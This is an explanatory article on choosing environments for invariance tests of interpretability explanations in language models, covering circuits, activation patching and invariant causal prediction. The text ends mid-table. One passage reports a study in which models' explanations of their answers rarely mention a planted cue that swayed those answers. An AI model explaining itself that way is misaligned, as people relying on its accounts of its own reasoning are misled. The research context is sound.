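# Choosing environments for invariance tests on the internals of language models

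## What is an invariance test on a language model's internals, and what counts as an environment?

An invariance test on a language model's internals checks whether an explanation of some behaviour in terms of the model's inner workings still holds when circumstances change. The researcher sorts the cases into groups, called environments, tests the explanation within each one and compares the results. An environment may consist of prompts that share a sentence pattern, prompts in one language, or a single snapshot of the model from partway through training. The rule that assigns cases to environments is called the partition.

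The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say the field is needed because developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The paper divides the work into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Invariance tests are part of validation.

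### Two recurring tasks

Much of the evidence concerns two small language tasks. One is subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to match a verb to its subject in number, so that "The books on the table" continues with "are". In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) gave neural networks the sentence up to the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", and had them guess singular or plural. They worried that a network could rely on a surface cue, a feature of the wording that usually points to the right answer but isn't what the test is meant to study. For example, a network could "agree with the most recent noun", which works on most sentences but fails on "The keys to the cabinet". On Wikipedia text, a baseline network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, had an error rate of 4.2%. The rate rose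 to 46.4% on sentences where the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject.

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes a sentence about two people. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model. They generated prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for different names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the other name 99.3% of the time. They proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

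### Components, circuits, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers, such as the list at the word "John" after the fifth layer of GPT-2 small, are called activations. The model's components compute them. The main components are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and feed-forward blocks, which transform each position separately. For example, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9) mostly picks out "Mary" on IOI prompts and copies it towards the output. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Researchers often summarise behaviour as a logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of the main wrong one. GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI averages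 3.56.

Activation patching is the standard way to find out which components matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run of the model with activations stored from a run on a different input. The same technique also goes by "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". An example from *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes three runs:

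1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with its Eiffel Tower value.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two prompts.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) turn attention away from the repeated name. The Name Mover heads, including 9.9, copy the remaining name to the output.

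To see whether a circuit suffices, a researcher runs the model with everything outside the circuit switched off, usually by fixing it at an average value or at its value on a contrasting prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives. On IOI the circuit reached 87% of the full logit difference. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a version with a baseline:

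faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with every component switched off. If m is 3 for G, −1 for ∅ and 2 for C, faithfulness is 3/4. The ideal is 1. A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit does better at the task than the full model, which counts against the circuit as an explanation of the model.

The usual measure of structural overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of items in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 score 60/140, or 0.43. The score looks low even though each circuit contains 60 of the other's 100 connections.

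Other explanations concern a direction, which is a vector in activation space that represents a concept. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found one for grammatical number in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The outputs of one attention head separate along a line, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other. Adding the vector to that head's output makes the model more likely to predict a plural verb.

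A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations. *Under the Hood* (2018) used probes, under the name "diagnostic classifiers", to study how recurrent networks, an older type of language model, keep track of subject-verb agreement. For instance, a probe might predict whether the subject was singular from the network's state just before the verb. If it succeeds, the information is present in that state, but the network might not use it.

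### Why researchers test for invariance

Anyone with a language model's weights can see how its components are connected. But nobody has the true causal graph of a large model at the level of human concepts, which would confirm that head 9.9 moves names or that some vector represents plurality. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes the consequence using equivalence classes. Evidence narrows the possible explanations to a set that the available experiments cannot tell apart, and only a new kind of variation can divide that set further. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data will show which of the two a vector represents.

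So an explanation needs support of some other kind, and one way to get it is to test whether the explanation still holds when the inputs change. This idea has a formal precedent in invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that looks for causes among relations that stay stable across environments. Past failures also motivate it. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes that fail when the inputs shift. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. One recurring pattern was stating findings from a single distribution of prompts as though they held beyond it.

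A circuit can score well on pooled data even when it combines different mechanisms for different tasks. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, arithmetic and "entity binding" (prompts that list which object is in which box and then query one box), and ran ordinary circuit discovery on the mixture in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They got one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit they found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. The pooled circuit was mostly a union of two mechanisms, but this could not be seen from its scores. Only separate testing on each task revealed the difference, which is the basic reason for dividing cases into environments.

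### The usual partitions

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) takes the natural environment for a language model to be the context of a question, such as a persona, a discipline, a framing or a language. It adds that nothing fixes in advance which environments are admissible. In work on internals, most partitions fall under one of these headings:

- Template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, look for agreement circuits one sentence frame at a time, because they find that different frames activate different circuits.
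- Paraphrase. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures how much a circuit changes when the same task comes in other words.
- Language. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compare the heads behind verb agreement across 29 languages.
- Domain or dataset. Rai and colleagues keep a task's logic and swap its material, for instance single-letter labels in place of people's names.
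- Token frequency. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, sort a model's vocabulary by how often each word occurs in the training text. They then build copying prompts (A B C D … A B C, answer D) from one frequency band at a time.
- Training stage. Here the prompts stay put and the model changes. Makou and colleagues point to earlier work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed the IOI circuit through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models, a family of open research models.

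Random halves of one dataset make poor environments because they differ only by chance, with no surface cue separating them. They can still be used to measure how much a result varies when nothing of interest has changed.

The choice of partition matters because each one can expose only the rival explanations that it distinguishes from the favoured one. Suppose a researcher explains agreement by the subject's number and tests this explanation on sentences about sport and sentences about cooking. The most-recent-noun rule will probably do about as well in both groups, so the test doesn't rule it out. Splitting the sentences by whether the most recent noun matches the subject in number does rule it out, because the rule fails when the two differ.

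Wang and colleagues give an example from IOI, although it concerns the model's answers and not its internals. When they inserted a middle sentence that mentions the right name a second time, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Either the repeated name or the longer prompt could have caused the rise. In a third group of prompts, the inserted sentence mentioned the other name instead, and the share was 0.4%, which ruled out the extra length. The original prompts and the first altered set alone could not have distinguished the two explanations.

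### What has to stay the same

The claim that an explanation is invariant is incomplete until someone specifies which property is supposed to stay the same. Published tests check at least four different properties, and their results can disagree.

Many invariance tests find a circuit in each environment and measure how much the circuits' components overlap. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines circuit stability as the consistency of a model's circuit across subtasks and proposes it as a way to assess the model. Gidi and colleagues use a graded version of this comparison. They patch each attention head in turn, record how far it restores the correct verb form, and correlate the heads' scores between languages.

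They take absolute values before correlating because they want to compare where the important heads are, not the direction of their effects. This is reasonable for their question, but it leaves out the size and sign of an intervention's effect, which a test may also hold fixed. A head that promotes the right verb in one language and suppresses it just as strongly in another would count as a match in their main analysis, but anyone planning to intervene on that head would consider it a failure.

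Effect size is the concern of Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. If patching a head moves the logit difference by +0.5, does the head still contribute +0.5 once a head upstream of it has changed? Patching one place at a time generally cannot answer this, so Kadu and colleagues intervene on both. Write y(A, B) for the logit difference given the states of an upstream head A and a downstream head B, with a and b for their original outputs and a′ and b′ for replacements. The quantity of interest is

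[y(a′, b′) − y(a′, b)] − [y(a, b′) − y(a, b)]

which is zero when B's effect does not depend on A. For an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover head in the IOI circuit, the Name Mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts met the preset size criteria in all 8 templates. The effect carried over well, then, although Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved.

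A test can also require the relation between an internal variable and the output to stay the same across environments. For example, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used English sentences to find a direction for grammatical number in Gemma 2B. When they added it while the model read Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the predicted verb became plural, and subtracting it when the subject was plural made the verb singular. A constant relation does not guarantee a constant effect size. Suppose the logit difference rises by 2 for every unit of some variable in both of two environments. If a patch shifts the variable by 1 unit in one environment and by 3 in the other, the measured effects are 2 and 6, even though the relation is the same in both.

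Finally, a researcher can test transfer by taking a circuit, probe or intervention from one environment, i, and running it in another, j. Rai and colleagues measure the shortfall on j's prompts as the faithfulness of j's own circuit minus the faithfulness of i's circuit. They count a failure only when the shortfall exceeds what resampling the test prompts would produce. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. Unlike the Jaccard index, transfer can depend on direction, since a circuit from i may work on j while the circuit from j fails on i.

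### One circuit, two verdicts

The IOI circuit shows how far these criteria can diverge. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on prompts designed to defeat the three-step algorithm. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" in the middle, so both names occur twice and discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. GPT-2 small still handles both kinds of prompt, and on DoubleIO it gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name about 89% of the time.

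When Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit afresh on each new kind of prompt, every component of the original circuit turned up again. The overlap in connections was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. On the criterion of shared components the explanation passes easily. They also ran the original circuit, unaltered, on the new prompts, this time taking faithfulness as the plain ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's:

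| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's logit difference falls on the new prompts, while the circuit's barely changes. By the last row, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's, which it should reproduce, so the explanation fails to transfer.

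Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to running circuits in isolation. Switching off everything outside the circuit leaves the second "John" as the only word with a path into the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit always suppresses "John". In the full model, the second "Mary" also has a path, and one of the S-Inhibition heads divides its attention between the two names. The failure is therefore partly due to the evaluation procedure, though it also shows that the original circuit left out some connections. This evidence is consistent with the claim that the same heads take part in all three kinds of prompt, but it contradicts the claim that these heads and connections are enough to reproduce the model. It also contradicts the three-step algorithm, which gives no answer on prompts that the model usually gets right.

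## When does surviving a change of environment count as evidence of a cause?

Statisticians have an answer for ordinary data, and part of it applies to language models. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for the causes of an outcome among many candidate variables. It relies on the observation that if a set of variables contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between that set and the outcome stays the same when other things in the system change. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Inferring a cause from a stable relation is harder, because sets of variables that are not the causes can also have a stable relation to the outcome.

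### Invariant causal prediction

Call the outcome Y. For a language model, Y might be whether the model picks a plural verb, and the candidate variables might be features of the sentence or activations inside the network. The method assumes that some set T of candidates satisfies

P(Y | T) in environment e = P(Y | T) in environment f, for every pair of environments e and f.

The invariance condition allows the candidate causes of Y to be distributed quite differently in each environment. The direct causes of Y meet the condition as long as no environment changes how Y responds to them. Indirect causes, or an incomplete list of the direct ones, may fail it. According to Bühlmann, environments must not act on Y directly or change the mechanism that links the candidates to Y, and ideally they should shift the candidates.

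Nobody knows T in advance, so the method searches for it:

1. Take every subset of the candidates, including the empty set, and test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return only the variables that appear in every subset kept (the intersection).

If each test has significance level α, the returned set R satisfies P(R ⊆ T) ≥ 1 − α. This is because T is one of the subsets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever T survives, R contains nothing outside T, since R is the intersection of the surviving subsets. So at α = 0.05, the chance of returning even one false cause is at most 5%. This holds even if the environments barely differ, provided they meet the assumption.

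Simulations support this. Peters and colleagues generated data from 100 kinds of causal system, with 1,000 data sets for each, and their method kept false selections at or below 5%. The error rates of the other methods they tried reached 40% or more. The tradeoff is that their method often finds few causes. It found eight causal links when applied to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with normal yeast as one environment and strains that each lacked one gene as the other. Bühlmann reports that six of the eight matched strong effects in deletion experiments held back for checking.

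### A worked example

In the earlier example of subject-verb agreement, let M (for meaning) be 1 if the subject is plural, let F (for surface form) be 1 if the most recent noun is plural, and let Y be 1 if the model picks a plural verb. Suppose the model is perfect and uses only the subject, so that Y always equals M and F has no effect.

Environments A and B are the sentences about sport and about cooking from the earlier example. In both, half the subjects are plural and the most recent noun agrees with the subject in 95% of sentences, so the verb is plural in 95% of sentences with F = 1. For environment C, a researcher builds sentences in which 80% of the subjects are plural and sets F by coin flip. F then carries no information about M, so the share of plural verbs among sentences with F = 1 is the overall share, 0.80.

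| Set tested | Quantity compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | P(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F | P(Y = 1 given F = 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| M | P(Y = 1 given M = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M and F | P(Y = 1 given M = 1 and F = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With A and B alone, all four sets pass. One of them is the empty set, so the intersection is empty and the procedure returns no variables. M predicts the verb better than F (100% against 95%), but that is a reason based on fit. Invariance across A and B gives no reason to prefer M to F, or to prefer either to no variable at all.

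With all three environments, the empty set fails because the overall share of plural verbs rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and {F} fails because 0.95 drops to 0.80. That leaves {M} and {M, F}, which have only M in common, so the procedure returns M.

Environment C differs from the others in two respects, which have separate effects. Suppose F is a coin flip in C but only half the subjects are plural. F still fails, with 0.95 against 0.50. But the overall share of plural verbs is now 0.50 everywhere, so the empty set passes and the procedure again returns nothing. Establishing M is therefore harder than ruling out F, because it requires an environment that shifts M itself. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) makes the general point that interventions on the causes are what distinguish the full set of causes from its subsets.

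Suppose instead that 80% of the subjects in C are plural but F agrees with M in 95% of sentences, as before. The share of plural verbs given F = 1 rises to 0.99, and the share given F = 0 rises from 0.05 to 0.17, so F fails the invariance test. But guessing the verb from F is still right in exactly 95% of sentences in all three environments, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would miss this failure. The condition applies to the whole distribution of the outcome given the variable, and a single score can stay the same when that distribution changes.

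### Testing one nominated explanation

Tests on a language model's internals usually don't search over all the candidate explanations. The researcher picks one, such as a circuit or a direction, and checks whether it holds across environments. This loses the protection against false positives, which comes from taking the intersection of all the candidates that pass.

When a researcher nominates F and tests it on A and B, the significance level limits only the chance of rejecting an explanation that really is invariant. F's relation to Y is invariant across A and B, so a test at α = 0.05 passes F about 95% of the time, and collecting more sentences from the same two sources doesn't lower that rate. The full procedure would have returned nothing from the same data.

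The full search is rarely feasible inside a network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) shows that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first used ordinary regression to shortlist ten candidates per gene and then tested subsets of at most three. Patching scores could supply a similar shortlist of heads. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, but the guarantee then depends on the shortlist containing the true causes.

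Newer methods avoid testing subsets one by one, or get more information from the results. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the intersection is often empty and computes a probability for each candidate set instead. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each variable's effect varies between environments. Both methods still need environments that differ, although the number that theory requires ranges from two in total to one for each candidate variable.

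A precaution that takes less work is to run the same test on a few rival explanations, always including the empty set. Peters and colleagues recommend starting with the empty set, because if it passes, the intersection of all the passing sets is empty and the search can stop. In the example, testing the empty set and F on A and B would have shown that a pass for M meant very little.

### Three ways a partition misleads

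**The surface cue's correlation stays the same.** A and B have this problem. Using twenty topics instead of two makes no difference if the most recent noun agrees with the subject in 95% of sentences on every topic. Small differences in agreement between environments help little. If agreement is 95% in one environment and 93% in another, and each has 200 sentences with F = 1, the expected gap of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.024, so F will usually pass. The partition has to change the correlation between the cue and the favoured explanation by enough for the test to detect.

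**The environment changes the mechanism.** Suppose each prompt in a new environment D begins with an instruction to give the wrong verb form, and the model obeys. The probability of a plural verb given a plural subject is 1 in A and 0 in D, so M fails the invariance test. But M still explains every answer in A, and the failure shows only that the relation between M and Y is different in D.

The network's weights are the same in A and D, so in one sense its mechanism never changed. The relation between M and Y changed because the explanation leaves out an input, the instruction. When the environments are training stages, the weights themselves differ. A hidden influence on Y can also break the relation if it is common in one environment but rare in another. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) drops the invariance assumption for this reason.

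In these cases the full procedure is usually conservative. Bühlmann shows that, under a further technical condition, no set passes if environments act directly on Y and there are enough data, so the procedure returns nothing. Someone testing a single explanation sees only that it failed. For cases where a few environments may have altered the mechanism, Peters and colleagues suggest a looser test that accepts a set if it is invariant in all but a stated number of environments, without specifying beforehand which ones.

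A change can also affect only part of the relation. *Against All Likelihood* gives a regression example in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. X1 and the noise in Y both have variance e², where the environment sets the number e, and the noise in X2 has variance 1. Regressing Y on X1 gives a slope of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on X2 gives a slope of e²/(e² + ½), which is 0.67 when e = 1 and 0.89 when e = 2. Comparing slopes therefore identifies the cause. But Y scatters more widely around X1 as e grows, so a test for identical distributions would reject the true cause. Bühlmann's remedy is to test only the part of the relation that the researcher assumes to be fixed, so the researcher has to choose that part before testing.

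**The partition depends on the model's output.** Suppose the model now picks the wrong verb in a random 10% of sentences, so that the probability of a plural verb given a plural subject is 0.9. M is still the cause. A researcher who wants to know whether the explanation holds even when the model makes mistakes sorts the sentences into right and wrong answers. The probability of a plural verb given a plural subject is then 1 among the right answers and 0 among the wrong ones. M fails the test by the largest possible margin because sorting by correctness fixed both probabilities in advance.

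The same thing happens less noticeably when a researcher removes wrong answers from one environment but not from another. The figures are then 1 and 0.9, and with a few hundred sentences the test will reject M.

Peters and colleagues require that the split not be a function of the outcome Y, of anything Y affects, or of hidden variables that influence Y. Topic, template and prompt length meet the first two conditions because they are fixed before the model runs, but correctness and a grader's score do not. If Y is itself an internal activation, the split also must not depend on anything computed from Y in later layers.

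Bühlmann allows a researcher to find environments by clustering the data, as long as the clusters use only variables that Y does not affect. This is risky in a language model. Activations in the last layers come before the output, but they may contain nearly everything that decides it, including whatever led to the 10% of errors, so clustering on them can come close to sorting the data by the answer.

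### Stable relations that are not causal

An invariant relation may not be causal, even when the partition is good. Suppose GPT-2 small had an attention head, K, whose output always matched the subject's number but which no later component used. The probability of a plural verb given K = 1 would be 1 in A, B and C, so K would pass every test, but switching it off would not change the model's output. K and Y are correlated because a common cause, M, known as a confounder, affects both in the same way in every environment.

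The full procedure's result here depends on the list of candidates. If M, K and F are all on it, {M} and {K} both pass, and because they have no member in common, the procedure returns nothing. If the researcher left M off the list, only {K} and {K, F} pass, and the procedure wrongly returns K.

The problem is worst when the copy is exact. If K matched M in only 90% of sentences, at random and at the same rate everywhere, the figure for K would be 0.90 in A and B but 0.97 in C, where plural subjects are more common, so K would fail the test. Bühlmann cites a more general result that allows for hidden confounders. Under a condition called faithfulness, the procedure still returns only direct or indirect causes of Y, with probability at least 1 − α. Roughly, faithfulness means that variables are never unrelated through an exact coincidence in the system. An exact copy violates faithfulness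 because once K is known, the environment gives no further information about Y, even though the environment affects Y through M. Copies are plausible in a language model, which can hold the same information at several layers and positions.

A consequence of the outcome can also predict it in every environment. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, warn that "downstream readouts" in biology may do this without being part of the mechanism that produces the outcome. The counterpart in a language model is a late activation that only reflects a decision made earlier. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, expect stable representations to line up with causal mechanisms only if the environments supply plenty of interventions and the causal structure is roughly modular, meaning that one part can change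 while the others stay the same.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues offer a vocabulary for saying exactly what a test has established. They ask researchers to state:

- the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly;
- the class of interventions that the claim covers;
- the equivalence class that the evidence leaves.

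For agreement, an estimand might be the average change in the logit difference, over sentences from eight templates, when a researcher replaces one head's output. "What does this head do?" is not an estimand, because no single quantity would answer that question.

In the worked example, if invariance is the only evidence, environments A and B leave M and F in the same equivalence class. Adding C removes F, but the exact copy K stays in the class with M however many environments the researcher adds. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them.

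Joshi and colleagues also sort claims using the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
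| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it extends to new jailbreaks |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

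Adding environments to an invariance test can make a finding more general, but it doesn't turn an association into an intervention effect. If a probe decodes plurality from layer 6 in twenty templates, the finding is still an association, now established for twenty templates. If patching a head changes the verb in all twenty, the finding is an intervention effect, established for the same twenty. Switching templates is also an intervention, but on the prompt, so it can show how the wording affects the output but not, by itself, what the head contributes.

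Joshi and colleagues also used the ladder to estimate how many claims in their 50 papers could be read as going too far. Claims worded for a higher rung than the method reached made up 53.5% of those they could score, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Most were one rung too high, typically a patching result described with "encodes" or "the circuit". Another 12.4% of all scored claims were two rungs too high, such as a probing result described with "the model represents". The mean overall rate was highest, at 64%, in the 16 papers on circuit discovery.

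These figures are rough. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the annotations. When seven models repeated them, agreement on the claims' rungs was only moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The coding rules also gave "may encode" the same rung as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 claims that depended only on conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47%. They present the result as a finding about language and say it does not mean that the underlying experiments are unreliable.

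### What a pass or a fail supports

A pass shows that the stated property held across the environments tested, to within the precision of the test, and counts against any rival explanation that predicted a detectable change. It does not show that the property holds in environments that differ in other ways. *Against All Likelihood* quotes the philosopher James Woodward on this point, who holds that calling a relation invariant is incomplete until one says under which changes. A pass also does not show that the explanation is unique, since M and K can pass the same test. The worked example supports the claim that "the subject-number account held across three sets of sentences, one of which separated it from the most-recent-noun rule", but the broader claim that "the model uses subject number" needs more evidence.

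A failed test shows that one fixed relation does not hold across all the environments. Before giving up the explanation, a researcher can check whether the split depended on the output, perhaps through filtering, and whether the explanation works within each environment separately. If it does, the mechanism may differ between environments, or an omitted input may have changed, as with the instruction to answer wrongly. If the explanation fails within one environment, it is wrong or incomplete there. If the environments differ in several respects at once, as datasets often do, the result does not show which difference mattered.

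Failing a test also doesn't show that a claim is false. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a language model explaining its answer reuses the computation that produced it. The experiments placed a cue to a wrong option in the prompt. In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Several internal measures at first seemed to show that the explanation had access to the cue's effect, but in three models none of them held up against a matched control. The paper concludes that reuse is "not established" for the pathway tested, though the model might still use a different one.

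### What interventions add

Environments show how the network behaves on inputs that someone has found or written. If M and K agree on every possible input, no choice of prompts will separate them, but an intervention on the network can. A researcher can set K to "plural" while the rest of the network still represents the subject as singular, a combination no prompt would produce, and see whether the verb changes. This also shows the direction of the effect, because changing a consequence of the decision doesn't change the decision.

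*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. It identifies a part of the activations that stays stable across paraphrases of a text, then replaces that part with its value from another text. The model's predictions barely moved when the other text was a paraphrase, but changed a great deal when it had a different meaning. A component like K, which the model never uses, could also be stable under paraphrase, but the large change in predictions is evidence that the model does use this part.

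Interventions can also mislead if the second prompt is poorly chosen, because a patch copies everything the activation contains. Suppose a researcher working in environment A tests M by patching activations from singular-subject sentences into plural-subject ones. In 95% of the singular-subject sentences, the most recent noun is also singular. Patches from randomly chosen sentences will therefore usually carry the value of F along with that of M, and either could cause a change in the verb. To separate the two, the researcher has to pair sentences that differ in M but match in F. Environment C provided the same separation by other means.

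Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind causal claims from activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive, and the measured behaviour must reflect the property of interest. None of the ten papers they read had a section stating such assumptions. They found none in a second check of 30 papers either, but that check covered only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full texts.

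The assumptions can fail in practice. Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues, who patched what looked like the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same small subspace produced the same change, so the effect could not be attributed to the first direction alone.

Patching results also depend on the prompts used to produce them. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat transfer to other distributions as part of the evidence that a steering direction (a vector added to activations to shift behaviour) is a stable causal variable. They also want the direction to affect only the intended concept, and ideally want interventions on it to combine properly with the rest of the model's computation.

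## Do explanations survive a change of template or paraphrase?

Published results on rewording seem to contradict each other. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, one team used a single sentence frame and found exactly the same circuit every time it drew new prompts. Another team used 15 frames and found circuits with almost no connections in common. Whether an explanation survives depends on what the new wording changes, which model is tested, and whether the researcher compares circuits for single prompts or circuits averaged over many.

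### How researchers reword a prompt

There are three common methods:

- A new frame. The researcher writes several sentence frames and fills their slots from the same word lists. "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Sara gave a drink to" becomes "After Lisa and Sara went to the garden, Sara gave a drink to".
- A new role order. The frame stays and the first two names trade places, as in "Then, Sara and Lisa went to the garden. Sara gave a drink to". Researchers call the original order ABBA (Lisa, Sara, Sara, and the answer Lisa) and the new one BABA.
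- A paraphrase. The whole prompt changes freely, so "What is the official language of France?" might become "Which language holds official status in France?"

Swapping the names is the most controlled change because the prompt keeps the same words and length. A new template keeps the rule for the right answer but may alter the prompt's length, punctuation and grammar. A paraphrase is meant to keep only the meaning, so if a circuit changes under paraphrase, the researcher can't tell whether vocabulary, word order or tone was responsible.

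Frames make it easy to check that the task is the same, since the right answer in IOI is always the name that occurs once before the blank. But the meaning can differ between frames. In some of the frames that Wu and colleagues used, the two people go somewhere together, and in others they have a long argument.

Someone has to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and that can be hard. For a request to describe the cognitive benefits of regular meditation, the data set behind *Invariant Features in Language Models* counts "the mental effects of consistent meditation practice" as the same request but "the psychological benefits of regular meditation practice" as a different one. The paper also tests ambiguous cases, such as whether "I saw the man with a telescope" means the same as "I saw the man who was holding a telescope", since the speaker could have been the one using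 the telescope.

A researcher can also require the model to answer correctly on every wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits only on IOI prompts that the model gets right. This keeps the study on the intended behaviour, but it carries the risk, described earlier, of selecting cases by the model's output. The risk is minor for GPT-2 small, which rarely gets standard IOI prompts wrong.

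### Circuits averaged over many prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the data. It examines EAP-IG, a widely used method that scores each connection by using gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in an activation) to approximate the effect of patching that connection. EAP-IG averages each connection's score over a data set and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

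The experiments covered GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models, one of them trained to follow instructions. They varied the data by redrawing prompts from a fixed data set with replacement, generating new data sets from the same templates and word lists, and paraphrasing the prompts. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 for redrawn prompts, 0.79 for new data sets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Taken at face value, these averages mean that paraphrasing prompts changes a circuit less than redrawing them does.

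Those averages cover different sets of tasks, because the agreement prompts had no paraphrases. Comparing results on single tasks is fairer. In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and must continue it with a number above 42.

| Task and model | Redrawn prompts | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
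| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

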